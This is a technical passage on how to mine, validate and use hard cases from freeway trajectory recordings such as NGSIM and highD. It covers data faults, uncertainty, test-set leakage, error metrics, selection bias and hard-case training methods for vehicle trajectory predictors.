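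*On the assessment of vehicle trajectory data accuracy* (2011) tested all the NGSIM recordings for jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), the consistency of the tracks, and the frequencies present in the motion. Such tests help find tracks to inspect, but Coifman and Li (2022) point out that they miss any error that looks like reasonable driving. For example, a slow drift of several meters stays within all the limits above.

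Smoothing reduces random noise but also makes real events look weaker. Thiemann and colleagues recommend a smoothing width of 4 seconds for accelerations. At that width, one second of braking at 6 m/s² peaks at only about 0.7 m/s² in the smoothed data, so a search for hard braking would probably miss it. They also warn that smoothing positions makes lane changes look longer than they were.

Smoothing can also put information about the future into the predictor's input. Thiemann and colleagues' method averages over equal periods before and after each moment, extending three seconds each way for speeds, so the last speed given to the predictor includes part of the future it has to forecast. A driver who brakes just after the moment of prediction already appears to be slowing down, which makes the sample look easier than it was. The observed seconds should be smoothed using past positions only.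 Plausibility limits should be applied before any smoothing, because smoothing can hide the impossible motion caused by a swapped label.

### Rebuilt tracks and a second recording

Coifman and Li (2017), in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset*, conclude that cleaning the published tracks cannot repair them. For example, if one car's label is swapped onto another car, no calculation on the resulting track can recover where the first car went. Researchers have to return to the video, and two groups have done so for part of I-80.

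Zhang and Jin trained a neural network to pick out the vehicles' stripes and released new tracks for about 300 m of road. Their false detection rates were 2.7% to 4.2%, depending on the lane, and they counted a track as correct if its average error was under 15 feet (4.6 m). The new tracks followed stop-and-go waves much better than the originals. But even a 3% false detection rate could fill much of the top-ranked 5% of samples, so samples mined from these tracks would need checking too.

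Coifman and Li (2024) tracked the vehicles again by hand for the first of the three I-80 recording periods, which lasts about 15 minutes. This removed the false peaks in speed and acceleration at the camera joins and added 472 vehicles that NGSIM had left out because they were on the road section when filming began or ended. However, they kept the original sideways positions and lane-change times, so the new tracks can show whether a car really braked but not whether it changed lanes.

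*Calibrating the Local and Platoon Dynamics of Car-following Models* (2016) used corrected data, from an earlier reconstruction of the same period, but still removed the first and last five seconds of each track as a precaution. Most NGSIM tracks are long enough for that. In highD, it would leave only 3.6 seconds of the median track, too little for even one sample.

Repeating a search on highD is a good test of the mining method, because a single drone camera has no joins between views and the position error is about one pixel (10 cm). The recording still has weaknesses, because the software fills gaps of a few frames with predicted motion and smooths each track using all its detections, including later ones. highD also cannot confirm individual NGSIM cases, because its traffic is too different.

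### Correct recordings of futures nobody could foresee

A sample can be free of recording errors and still be impossible to forecast reliably. Suppose 100 drivers with indistinguishable histories approach a slower car, and 60 brake while 40 change lanes. Training a predictor on a million such drivers would make its estimate of the 60% more precise, but it still couldn't identify which drivers would brake. If it had to predict a single outcome for each driver, its best option would be to predict braking every time, which would be wrong for 40 of the 100. This uncertainty is called irreducible, or aleatoric. Reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty comes from too little training data. For example, a predictor trained on only three cars leaving the freeway at high speed may forecast a fourth badly, and more examples would help.

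Which errors are irreducible depends on the predictor's input. Turn signals might distinguish drivers who are about to change lanes from those about to brake, but none of the freeway tracks include them. The input's range also matters. Stop-and-go waves move backward through traffic at roughly 5 m/s, so a car driving toward one at 10 m/s can reach a wave that was 75 m ahead within a five-second forecast. Deo and Trivedi's predictor receives data only on vehicles within 27 m. If the wave is 60 m ahead, that predictor can't anticipate the braking however many samples it trains on, but one with a longer range could.

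Ding and Zhao's hardness score is high for samples with a common history and a rare continuation, which nearly describes an unforeseeable event. Samples with rare histories are more likely to involve reducible uncertainty. Neither score can show whether the uncertainty in a single sample is reducible, because a recording contains only one of the futures that could have followed.

Multiple forecasts provide some of the missing information. Suppose a predictor gives a 70% probability to gentle braking and 30% to a lane change, and the driver changes lanes. The likelier forecast may be wrong by 13 m while the other is nearly right. A large error for the likeliest forecast combined with a small minFDE suggests that the predictor included the plausible maneuvers and the driver took a less likely one. If minFDE is also large, none of the forecasts matched what the driver did.

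A predictor can achieve a small minFDE by scattering its forecasts widely, so its probabilities need checking too. Of the samples where it gives a lane change a 30% probability, about 30% should contain one.

### What disagreement between networks adds

A predictor may be uncertain because drivers vary or because it was trained on too few similar cases, and its probabilities alone do not show which. To help separate the two, the evaluator trains an ensemble (several networks for the same task) from different random starting points, preferably on different parts of the recording, and compares their predictions. The predictions should agree where the data determine the answer, even if that answer is "60% brake", but random differences in training make them diverge where the data are thin.

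For a choice between two maneuvers, entropy measures the uncertainty:

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is 1 bit when both are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. If network $m$ of $M$ gives a lane change the probability $p_m$, and $\bar p$ is the average of these probabilities, the disagreement is

$$D=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)$$

The last term, the average uncertainty within the networks, estimates the irreducible part, and $D$ estimates the reducible part. Three invented samples show the difference.

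| Lane-change probabilities from five networks | $H(\bar p)$ | Average within networks | Disagreement $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48%, 49%, 50%, 51%, 52% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5%, 10%, 50%, 90%, 95% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3%, 3%, 3%, 3%, 3% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

The top two rows have the same average forecast, 50%. In the top row, all five networks predict that either outcome could happen, so more samples of the same kind would probably not help. More data would probably help in the middle row, where the networks' forecasts disagree.

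In the bottom row, the networks are confident that the driver will stay in lane. If the track shows a lane change anyway, either the driver did something unlikely, the networks share a mistake, or the track is wrong. These samples should go to the video check first. If lane changes follow in much more than 3% of the samples with this confident prediction, unlikely choices by drivers cannot explain them all.

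Agreement between networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because networks with the same design, inputs and training data can make the same mistakes. $D$ will then be close to zero even though a better design would reduce the error. Recording faults can also look like irreducible uncertainty. The apparent bursts of speed at the I-80 camera joins always happen at the same places, but Deo and Trivedi's predictor measures positions from the target vehicle and does not receive the vehicle's location on the freeway. The networks in an ensemble of such predictors would therefore probably all treat the bursts as random. Adding the location to the input could lower the error by letting the networks learn where the cameras meet, but it would teach them nothing about driving.

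The evaluator can test more directly whether data would help by training the same network on a quarter, a half and all of the available recordings, and measuring its error on mined samples held out of training. Samples whose error keeps falling as data is added involve reducible uncertainty. If the error stays level, more of the same data is unlikely to help, and the evaluator should look at the video, the inputs and the network's design.

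## Testing predictors on mined subsets

A ranked list of hard, rare or dangerous samples needs more work before it can serve as a test set, even after reviewers have removed the recording faults. Its top few thousand entries may come from a few dozen drivers, some of whom may also appear in the predictor's training data.

### Counting events instead of windows

A typical car in highD yields about 140 overlapping samples. If it brakes hard for two seconds, starting halfway through its time in view, every sample has some of the braking in its five-second future. If all these samples score high, 20 such cars fill a subset of 2,800 samples. The average error on that subset looks precise, but it is based on only 20 braking events.

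This much overlap is normal. *From Cues to Horizons* (Ning, Bian and colleagues, 2026) extracts about 17 million samples from highD, roughly 150 per vehicle. *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026), a study of groups of five cars following one another, moves the window a full second at a time, which would still leave six samples of the braking car.

A simple remedy is to merge all high-scoring windows of one vehicle that start less than, say, five seconds apart into one event. The evaluator averages the error within each event and then across events, so that each braking maneuver counts once. Windows from cars that brake one after another in the same stop-and-go wave also need merging, because their errors have a common cause.

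If a predictor's error supplies the score, keeping only the highest-scoring window of each event exaggerates that error, because it selects the worst of 140 predictions. Averaging over the event avoids this, as does a fixed rule, such as always taking the window in which the braking starts one second after the moment of prediction.

The number of events should then guide the choice of mining ratio. If the errors in the selected events have a standard deviation of 6 m, the mean over 100 independent events is uncertain by about ±1.2 m, and the mean over 25 by about ±2.4 m. A stricter ratio therefore gives more extreme cases but a less certain average. Comparing two predictors event by event reduces this uncertainty, because both tend to do badly on the same events and much of the variation cancels. Reporting the result at several ratios also shows whether it depends on the cutoff.

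### Keeping the test traffic out of training

The evaluator should set the test data aside before mining. *PiP* (2020), a predictor that takes the automated car's own plan into account, follows a common practice on NGSIM and highD by assigning 70% of the trajectories to training and the rest to testing, then cutting them into eight-second segments. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* keeps all windows from one group of trajectories in the same subset. But it counts each appearance of a vehicle in a subset as a separate prediction, so a car that stays in view for a minute counts far more in the results than one that passes in ten seconds.

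Shi and colleagues went further and separated whole sites. They trained on four of the six highD locations and tested on the other two, and on exiD they trained on four and tested on three. No test vehicle can then appear in training, even as a neighbor, and learning how drivers behave at one ramp cannot inflate the test results. Their validation set is less strict because it is 20% of the samples from the training locations. If they drew those samples one by one, windows of the same car may appear in both training and validation, which could affect the choice of model but not the final test.

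*Protocol before progress* (2026) shows the effect of such leaks in ship data. It compares several ways of splitting recorded voyages, with a new window every hour. One network received absolute positions. When no vessel appeared in both training and validation data, its validation error was lowest after 14 passes through the training data and then rose. With a random split, the error kept falling until pass 29, because the network was learning the routes of vessels that were also in the validation data. Networks that received only motion relative to the vessel gained little from the leak. Deo and Trivedi's predictor also measures positions relative to the target, so leaks may inflate its results less than those of a network that receives each car's position on the road. Still, a site-level split takes little extra work and would remove the doubt.

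Splitting by site or recording can leave too little suitable traffic in the test set. *SSP-DMGTimeNet* tests on the last ten of highD's 60 recordings, but these supply only 1,847 of the study's 68,702 windows, or 2.7%. The study uses a mild form of mining, keeping only windows in which the leading car's speed both varied and dropped by more than the median for that recording, so the cutoff differs between recordings. It also tests the highD-trained network on NGSIM without retraining, which is a much harder test of transfer, although a rise in error could come from NGSIM's denser traffic or its noisier tracks.

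### Top-k% error and value-at-risk

Two measures of performance on difficult samples are common, and they can disagree. The top-k% error is the mean error $e_i$ over a set $S_k$ that contains the hardest k% of the samples:

$$T_k=\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{i\in S_k} e_i$$

Park and colleagues select $S_k$ once, using a pretrained predictor, and then test every other version on the same samples. *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction* (Thuremella, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for a different quantity, each predictor's mean error on its own worst k%.

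Value-at-risk, a term from finance, is a quantile of a predictor's own error distribution:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha=\min\{\,e:\ \text{at least a share } \alpha \text{ of the errors are} \le e\,\}$$

A 99% value-at-risk of 8 m means that 99% of the errors are 8 m or less. *Taming the Long Tail of Deep Probabilistic Forecasting* (2022) proposes using this measure for forecasting. *AMEND* (2024), a predictor made up of several specialized networks, reports it alongside top-k% errors.

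An invented test set of 100 samples shows how the measures can diverge. Retraining fixes the five worst samples but ruins five others.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Error on samples 1–5 | 10 m | 2 m |
| Error on samples 6–10 | 2 m | 10 m |
| Error on the other 90 | 1 m | 1 m |
| Top 5%, list fixed before retraining | 10 m | 2 m |
| Top 5%, predictor's own worst | 10 m | 10 m |
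| 97% value-at-risk | 10 m | 10 m |

The result on the fixed list looks like a great success, but the car's predictions would be off by 10 m just as often as before. A fixed list tests whether a predictor now handles certain known cases, while the other two measures describe how bad its errors still are, wherever they occur.

A milder effect may have occurred in one of Park and colleagues' comparisons on the Waymo data. Retraining only the output stage of a network lowered the minADE on the preselected worst 1% from 4.81 m to 4.45 m, while the 99.9% value-at-risk stayed at 8.42 m.

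Value-at-risk does not change if the errors beyond the quantile double, whereas the mean over a predictor's own worst samples does. Estimating extreme quantiles also takes a lot of data. On Ding and Zhao's 2,000 samples, a 99.9% value-at-risk would depend on the two or three largest errors, any of which could be a tracking fault.

### The predictor that chooses the samples looks worse

A fixed list is also unfair if one of the predictors under test chose it. Suppose two predictors, A and B, are equally good, and their errors on a sample are

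$$e_A=\mu+d+n_A,\qquad e_B=\mu+d+n_B$$

Here $\mu$ is the average error, $d$ is the sample's difficulty for both predictors, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are independent quirks of what each network learned. Suppose $d$, $n_A$ and $n_B$ each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. Each predictor's errors then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, about 1.41.

The top 5% of a bell curve averages 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, so A averages 2.06 × 1.41 = 2.9 units above $\mu$ on its own worst 5%. Half of that comes from difficulty and half from A's bad luck. B shares the difficulty but not the bad luck, so it averages only 1.5 units above $\mu$ on the same samples. B therefore seems far better on hard samples, but A would seem far better if the samples were B's worst 5%.

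Thuremella and colleagues compared three Transformer-based predictors, MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot, on the city recordings in nuScenes. The table gives the mean final displacement error of the forecast that each predictor rated most likely.

| Samples | MTR | Wayformer | AutoBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.59 m | 6.77 m | 8.08 m |
| MTR's worst 10% | 20.85 m | 13.77 m | 13.91 m |
| Each predictor's own worst 10% | 20.85 m | 21.72 m | 23.91 m |

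AutoBot's error is 23% higher than MTR's overall but 33% lower on MTR's worst samples. On those samples, MTR's error is 14.3 m above its own average, while AutoBot's is 5.8 m above its average and Wayformer's is 7.0 m above its average. AutoBot's and Wayformer's increases are therefore 41% and 49% of MTR's, close to the half in the example.

Thuremella and colleagues take this as a sign that the predictors have different strengths. They add that all three share only 15% to 18% of the cases in each predictor's worst 10%. The predictors may well differ in this way, but neither figure is enough to show it. If their errors were built as in the example, three equally good predictors with no specialties would share about 16%. The low overlap does confirm that no single list can cover the worst failures of several networks, at least in city traffic.

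Language model researchers encountered the same problem earlier. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) describes test questions chosen because one model got them wrong. Other models built on the same pretrained network never rose in the ranking on these questions, and often fell. Choosing driving cases that one trajectory predictor gets wrong would probably also disadvantage another predictor with the same architecture and training data.

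*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) also objects that such filtering removes test cases for skills the filtering model already has. If MTR handles ordinary lane changes well, a test set of MTR's failures will contain few of them, and a new predictor that fails on them could go unnoticed. Adding a random sample of everyday traffic to the test set guards against this.

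### Pooled errors and outside criteria

One remedy is to select the samples by the average error of all the predictors under test. In the example, A and B then get equal results, as they should. A predictor whose errors were not used in the selection still has an advantage, but this advantage shrinks as the pool grows. The figures are average errors above $\mu$ on the selected 5%, for equally good predictors.

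| Predictors in the pool | Each member of the pool | A newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

A benchmark that pools today's predictors will therefore make next year's look better than they are, and its maintainers have to select the samples again whenever they add a competitor. A pool can also give too much weight to one kind of predictor. If it contains A, a near-copy of A, and B, then A and its near-copy together influence the selection more than B does, and A averages 2.8 units against B's 2.2.

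Chen, Pourkeshavarz and Rasouli (2023), in *CRITERIA*, ran five predictors on the Argoverse 1 validation set. They averaged the five minFDEs for each scenario and labeled the top 10% hard, the next 45% medium and the rest easy. They also divided the scenarios by road layout and by distance traveled, which gave 12 groups. The table compares all scenarios with the 1,124 hard ones that involve turns and long trajectories.

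| minFDE | HiVT | MMTransformer | LaneGCN | FTGN | TNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 0.96 m | 1.08 m | 1.08 m | 1.08 m | 1.73 m |
| Hard turns, long trajectories | 4.34 m | 4.30 m | 4.51 m | 4.80 m | 7.38 m |

Three predictors perform equally well on average across the whole dataset but differ on the hard turns. MMTransformer also overtakes HiVT on these turns, but its 4 cm lead across 1,124 scenarios is too small to mean much.

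TNT came last on the hard turns partly because of how those turns were selected. Difficulty was a plain average of the five predictors' errors, so TNT, with its large errors, had the most influence on which scenarios counted as hard. Converting each predictor's errors to ranks before averaging would weight all five equally.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether forecasts were "admissible", meaning that they stayed on the road, followed the direction of the lane and kept to normal accelerations. HiVT, the most accurate predictor overall, did worst on the hard turns. But the test rejects any forecast of braking harder than 2 m/s², so it would reject a correct forecast of an emergency stop on a freeway.

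The alternative is to select cases with a criterion that uses none of the predictors under test, such as a density score, a danger measure or the error of a Kalman filter. The list then stays valid when new predictors appear. Such a criterion treats A and B equally only if its biases don't resemble those of either predictor. For example, a test set based on the errors of a constant-velocity filter is likely to be hardest for networks that do little more than extrapolate. For a freeway benchmark that several teams will share, an independent criterion still seems the better default, with a second list based on the predictors' pooled errors.

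### Holding out the most dangerous scenes

Stoler and colleagues built such a test from SafeShift's danger-oriented scores. They held out the top-scoring 20% of about 170,000 Waymo scenes for testing and used the rest for training and validation. They trained two predictors, MTR and an older recurrent network called A-VRNN. They measured displacement errors and a collision rate, which is the average number of other road users that a predicted trajectory hits if everyone else moves as recorded.

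| | Validation, lower-scoring scenes | Test, top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| MTR, minFDE | 1.59 m | 1.59 m |
| MTR, collision rate | 0.044 | 0.100 |
| A-VRNN, minFDE | 5.26 m | 5.55 m |
| A-VRNN, collision rate | 0.042 | 0.099 |
| Recorded tracks, collision rate | 0.005 | 0.017 |

The collision rates more than double, while MTR's final error stays at 1.59 m. This is good evidence that danger and prediction difficulty are different properties. Vehicles are closer together in dangerous scenes, so a forecast with the same error more often overlaps another road user.

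The recorded tracks also "collide", and their collision rate more than triples, partly because recorded collisions add to SafeShift's score. The difference between MTR's collision rate and the recorded rate still rises from 0.039 to 0.083, so most of the increase comes from the predictor.

Stoler and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of distribution shift, meaning that the test scenes differ from those seen in training. In such a split, the test scenes are more dangerous and the predictor has not trained on any dangerous scenes. Their figures can roughly separate these two effects. Weighted by the number of scenes, MTR's two collision rates average about 0.056. When Stoler and colleagues split the scenes at random instead, so that MTR also trained on dangerous scenes, its rate was 0.061 to 0.062. Training without the dangerous scenes evidently did not raise the overall rate, so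 most of the increase probably comes from the test scenes being more dangerous. Testing the MTR trained on the random split on the same top 20% would settle the question.

Collision rate is no better than displacement error as the only measure, because forecasting fewer collisions is an improvement only if the drivers really did avoid them. When Stoler and colleagues changed MTR's training to favor forecasts that avoid collisions, the collision rate in testing fell from 0.100 to 0.086, but the minFDE rose from 1.59 m to 1.91 m.

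### Does a smaller error mean better driving?

The most relevant test of a predictor is how well a car drives using the predictor's forecasts. In *Measuring What Matters* (December 2025), Da and colleagues ran this test on 9,059 nuScenes scenarios. They trained MTR, AutoBot and Wayformer on Waymo data and connected each to the same planner, which received six forecasts per road user and chose the car's path in simulation. They scored the car's performance on a combination of collisions, jerk and travel time.

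They then correlated this score with several ways of evaluating the forecasts. They reversed the sign of the error measures, so a positive correlation means that more accurate forecasts go with better driving.

| Correlation with driving performance | MTR | AutoBot | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE, sign reversed | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.40 |
| minFDE, sign reversed | −0.34 | −0.39 | −0.41 |
| Spread of the forecasts | −0.59 | +0.61 | −0.59 |
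| ED-Eva, their combined score | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.18 |

The car drove better where the displacement error was larger, so Da and colleagues conclude that this error does not reflect what a predictor contributes to driving.

The correlations do not support a conclusion that strong, because each one compares different scenarios with the same predictor, and scenarios differ in many ways besides forecast quality. In traffic that barely moves, prediction errors are small and travel is slow, while on an open road errors are larger and travel is faster. This alone could produce negative correlations, and the breakdown fits that explanation, since smaller errors went with less efficient travel (−0.29 to −0.31) but had almost no relation to collisions (0.02 to 0.12). To choose between two predictors, a developer needs to know whether the car drives better in the *same* scenario with the more accurate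 one.

ED-Eva has a related weakness. For each scenario it computes

$$P_c\cdot\text{spread}-(1-P_c)\cdot\mathrm{ADE}$$

where $P_c$ is a network's estimate of the probability that the scene is critical. For MTR and Wayformer, both ingredients correlate negatively with driving performance. With a constant $P_c$, their weighted sum would have to correlate negatively too. The positive sign therefore comes from the way $P_c$ varies between scenarios, and it may say more about which scenes suit the planner than about the forecasts. Even the highest of the three correlations, 0.27, accounts for only about 7% of the variation in performance.

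A better design runs several predictors through identical scenes with the same planner and compares the outcomes. *Closing the Loop* (2025) describes a simulation framework for this, built with nuPlan and UniTraj, that includes several planners and scaled-down versions of current predictors. The disagreement may matter less for freeways, since Da and colleagues themselves consider highway driving a simple case where displacement error is often sufficient. That assumption is weakest for a mined subset of hard braking and abrupt merges.

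### Errors in the seconds before a collision

Ning and colleagues divided their test results by how soon a collision would follow. Their predictor estimates the danger from surrounding vehicles at one to five seconds ahead and learns how much weight to give each moment. They tested it on highD and on SHRP2, an American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving with sensors and cameras. SHRP2 includes labeled crashes and near-crashes, which other researchers had reconstructed as tracks seen from above. The table gives the minFDE after five seconds. The ten-second group includes the five-second group.

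| Group | highD, share | highD, error | SHRP2, share | SHRP2, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision within 5 s | 0.16% | 0.62 m | 5.16% | 2.51 m |
| Collision within 10 s | 2.51% | 0.54 m | 9.77% | 2.40 m |
| No collision | 97.49% | 0.37 m | 90.23% | 2.36 m |

The error is higher just before a "collision" than in ordinary driving, by 68% on highD but only 6% on SHRP2. The danger estimates also helped more on highD. Without them and the rough forecasts they depend on, the same network had errors of 0.89 m in the most urgent group and 0.44 m in the safe one.

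Ning and colleagues do not explain how they formed the highD groups, which is puzzling because they note that highD has no crash labels. If a "collision" there means that two vehicles would have collided at constant speed, the group consists of drivers who must have braked or swerved, since no crash happened. Selecting samples this way would make them harder to predict. The group may also be small. If the 0.16% refers to all 17 million samples, it is about 27,000 windows. One event can supply 125 windows at 25 per second, so the group might represent little more than 200 events.

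The SHRP2 result is more informative about real danger. Surprisingly, imminent crashes were barely harder to predict than ordinary driving. One possible reason is that reconstructing tracks from in-car sensors adds errors to every group, which would hide a difference between them. Another is that a driver who fails to react keeps going straight, which is easy to predict.

### From a mined subset back to the road

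About 5% of the SHRP2 samples come from the last five seconds before a collision. The researchers selected these events, so that figure doesn't show how much of their time drivers spend about to crash. Likewise, if a predictor misses by more than 2 m in 40% of the samples in a mined subset, that rate doesn't show how often it misses in traffic.

An evaluator can recover the rate for the whole recording by also testing a random sample of what the mining left out. With $w$ for the mining ratio and $r$ for the failure rates,

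$$r_{\text{all}}=w\,r_{\text{mined}}+(1-w)\,r_{\text{rest}}$$

If the mined subset makes up 5% of cases and has a failure rate of 40%, compared with 2% in the rest, the overall rate is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.9%. Almost half of all failures then lie outside the mined subset. The estimate also depends heavily on the random sample. If the 2% comes from 10 failures in 500 independent samples, the overall rate is uncertain by about 1.2 percentage points either way. Chen and colleagues instead give more weight to difficult scenarios in their overall diversity and admissibility scores. That may be reasonable for ranking predictors, but the results are not rates.

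Even a correctly weighted rate holds only for the recorded conditions. The highD samples were recorded in fair weather, so reweighting them cannot produce an estimate for a wet night.

### Crashes in a driving simulator

Mining cannot find crashes in a recording that has none, so *Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) generated them with volunteers in a driving simulator, a full car cab on a moving platform. The software repeatedly picked the computer-controlled vehicle that posed the greatest risk to the volunteer and made it brake hard or change lanes recklessly. Twelve people took part, and one withdrew with motion sickness. Their 22.5 hours of driving yielded 1,879 usable events, of which 717 (38%) ended in a collision.

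Even after retraining on the simulator data, MTR has an average minFDE of about 2.1 m on it, twice its 1.04 m on ordinary Waymo scenes. This average weights each group of events by its size. The error was 0.22 m where a collision followed the hazard within a second, 2.17 m in events without a collision, and 5.19 m where the collision came two to five seconds after the hazard. The study's opening comparison uses only the 5.19 m figure, which covers 11% of the events, so the error appears five times as large as on Waymo. The two datasets also differ in more than danger, so part of the gap may have other causes.

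In the final second, constant velocity was almost as good as MTR, with an error of 0.28 m, because a driver can't change a car's path much in that time. For the later collisions, constant velocity had an error of 14.9 m, so a test set that mixes the groups will hide where a trained predictor is useful.

Wang and colleagues also measured how often a predictor misses a crash, which happens when the driver hit another vehicle but none of the predictor's six forecasts does. MTR missed 10% of the collisions, or 24% when only its most likely forecast was counted. Forecasting more collisions can lower this miss rate, but it raises SafeShift's collision rate, which counts every forecast collision as a fault. A fair test needs both ordinary recordings and recordings of crashes, because a predictor that always forecasts that drivers will avoid a collision does well on the first, where they nearly always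 do, and fails on the second.

The simulator has its own bias because a hazard occurred about every 39 seconds, so the volunteers must have learned to expect the next one. Drivers on a real freeway can go years between emergencies, and many would react later or not at all.

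## Training predictors on mined hard cases

Engineers can also use a mined subset to change what a predictor learns. Ordinary training gives every sample the same weight, and easy samples far outnumber hard ones, so a network can reach a low average error while learning little about abrupt maneuvers. Giving the hard samples more influence should help. The main studies of this idea use data on pedestrians and city streets instead of NGSIM, highD or exiD, so they only suggest what would happen on a freeway.

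### Repeating hard samples or weighting them more

The simplest remedies are resampling, which shows the network each hard sample more often, and reweighting, which multiplies the sample's loss by a larger number. The loss is the error that training tries to reduce. With $L_i$ for the loss of sample $i$ and $w_i$ for its weight, reweighting minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i L_i$$

Each sample in the top 5% needs 19 times the weight of an ordinary sample for the group to make up half of the total training weight. Drawing these samples 19 times as often instead has the same effect on average.

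Makansi and colleagues tried both remedies and their own method, contrastive training. The table gives the mean minFDE over all test samples and over the 1% with the largest Kalman errors.

| Training | Pedestrians, all | Pedestrians, top 1% | nuScenes, all | nuScenes, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.32 m | 0.87 m | 0.32 m | 1.02 m |
| Resampling | 0.53 m | 1.22 m | 0.37 m | 1.33 m |
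| Reweighting | 0.56 m | 0.76 m | 0.58 m | 1.67 m |
| Contrastive | 0.32 m | 0.71 m | 0.30 m | 0.85 m |

Resampling increased both errors on both datasets, including the error on hard samples, which it was supposed to reduce. Makansi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, with the network memorizing the few unusual tracks it repeatedly trains on.

Wang and colleagues, who developed FEND, report that the original version of this network already resampled its nuScenes training data. The "resampling" row for nuScenes therefore probably shows the effect of further resampling, and provides little evidence about moderate resampling of data that hasn't been resampled before.

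Reweighting had a different effect when the network had to predict where a road user would appear in the image from a car's own camera. On nuScenes, the error on the hardest 1% fell from 36.2 to 16.2 (in image units, not meters), but the average error doubled from 7.1 to 14.5. With a second weighting formula, the error on the hardest 1% (15.5) was smaller than the average error (16.5). Those weights were clearly too large, and smaller ones might have reduced the error on hard cases without raising the average as much.

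Resampling looks less harmful in the more recent experiments by Park and colleagues than in the older study. They applied it to QCNet, a current predictor, on the Waymo data. The mean minFDE rose by 2%, but the benefit was also small, with the 99.9% value-at-risk falling from 8.42 m to 8.01 m.

### Weights that depend on what the driver did

Heavier weights also distort probabilities, and the displacement errors in these studies cannot show it. Suppose that 4% of drivers with a certain history change lanes in the next five seconds and the rest stay in their lane. A ranking by lateral error selects the lane changers, because they are the ones who departed from the forecast. If each of them then counts 19 times, the network sees lane changes in a share

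$$p'=\frac{wp}{wp+(1-p)}=\frac{19\times 0.04}{19\times 0.04+0.96}=44\%$$

of the training examples with this history. It will learn that nearly half of these drivers are about to change lanes. A planner that trusts this forecast will brake for many lane changes that never happen. Meanwhile minFDE may well improve, since it ignores probabilities.

The distortion arises because the ranking uses the future. Ding and Zhao's score for the rarity of the history does not use the future, so drivers with identical histories get identical weights, and the 4% stays at 4%. This is an advantage for training, even though the score looked weaker than their hardness score at finding large errors. An engineer who uses outcome-based weights can correct a simple case afterward by dividing the predicted odds by the weight. The correction is harder when weights vary from sample to sample.

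Training more heavily on hard cases also gives recording faults more influence. In the earlier example with 40 faulty samples among 2,000, half of the faults ended up in the top 100. If those 100 samples supply half of the training, the share of faulty samples in training rises from 2% to 10.5%. On NGSIM, a predictor could learn to forecast swerves that came from recording faults rather than from drivers.

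Lian and colleagues combine reweighting with extra inputs that describe how unusual the situation is, such as the spread of the target's recent speeds and its average speed relative to other traffic. These inputs use only data from the seconds before the prediction, so a car can also compute them while driving.

### Contrastive training step by step

Contrastive training changes how the network represents samples, without reweighting them. An encoder turns each sample into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and a decoder turns that vector into forecasts, so samples with similar feature vectors get similar forecasts.

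When Makansi and colleagues plotted the feature vectors of an ordinary network, they found the hard samples scattered among easy ones that they superficially resembled. They concluded that a hard sample surrounded by easy ones gets an easy sample's forecast. Their remedy pulls the hard samples together:

1. Before training, compute the Kalman error $s_i$ of every training sample.
2. Take a batch of 256 samples and compute the feature vector $z_i$ of each.
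3. For each sample $i$, call the samples with very similar Kalman errors its positives and those with very different errors its negatives. For this network, the thresholds make about 10% of the batch positive and 40% negative.
4. Compute a contrastive loss, which is small when $z_i$ is close to the positives and far from the negatives.
5. Add this loss to the ordinary prediction loss and adjust the network to reduce the sum.

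With $P_i$ for the set of positives, the contrastive loss of sample $i$ is

$$L_i^{\text{con}}=-\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j\in P_i}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

where $k$ runs over the samples that $i$ is compared with. The product $z_i\cdot z_j$ measures similarity, and $\tau$, set to 0.5, controls how strongly differences in similarity count.

Suppose a hard sample has a similarity of 0.2 to another hard sample, and 0.8 and 0.6 to two easy ones. The fraction in the formula is 15%, and the loss is 1.88. If training raises the similarity to the other hard sample to 0.8 and lowers the similarity to each easy one to 0.2, the fraction rises to 62% and the loss falls to 0.47.

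The network has to be trained on the sum of the prediction loss and the contrastive loss. With the contrastive loss alone, all the hard samples collapsed onto one point, and the network could not forecast anything. The weight of the contrastive loss also needed tuning, and was set to 1 on nuScenes and 50 on the pedestrian data.

Later results are mixed. *AMEND* reports a smaller gain on the same pedestrian recordings, with error on the top 1% falling from 0.89 m to 0.81 m, and no change in the 97% value-at-risk. The evidence is better for vehicles. In Park and colleagues' experiments with QCNet, contrastive training lowered the 99.9% value-at-risk by 20% on Waymo and 17% on Argoverse 2. Because that measure uses each network's own errors, the gain does not depend on a particular choice of hard samples.

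On a freeway, the Kalman error would be a poor guide to which samples should be grouped together. An unexpected lane change and an unexpected slowdown of 0.28 m/s² both produce a final error of 3.5 m, so steps 3 and 4 would train the network to represent these two maneuvers as similar.

### Grouping samples by the shape of their motion

FEND addresses this weakness. Wang and colleagues argue that samples can be hard for different reasons, such as a turn or an acceleration, and that a network should distinguish between them. They compress each complete trajectory, past and future, with an autoencoder and cluster the results. The contrastive loss then pulls each sample toward others in its cluster and toward the cluster's average, and pushes different clusters apart. It applies only to samples on which the network still has a sizable error after a warm-up period.

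The clusters can use future motion because the network needs them only during training, and on a car it receives only past motion. FEND also adds a hypernetwork, a small network that adjusts the decoder's parameters for each sample, so unusual samples do not have to share exactly the same decoder as ordinary ones.
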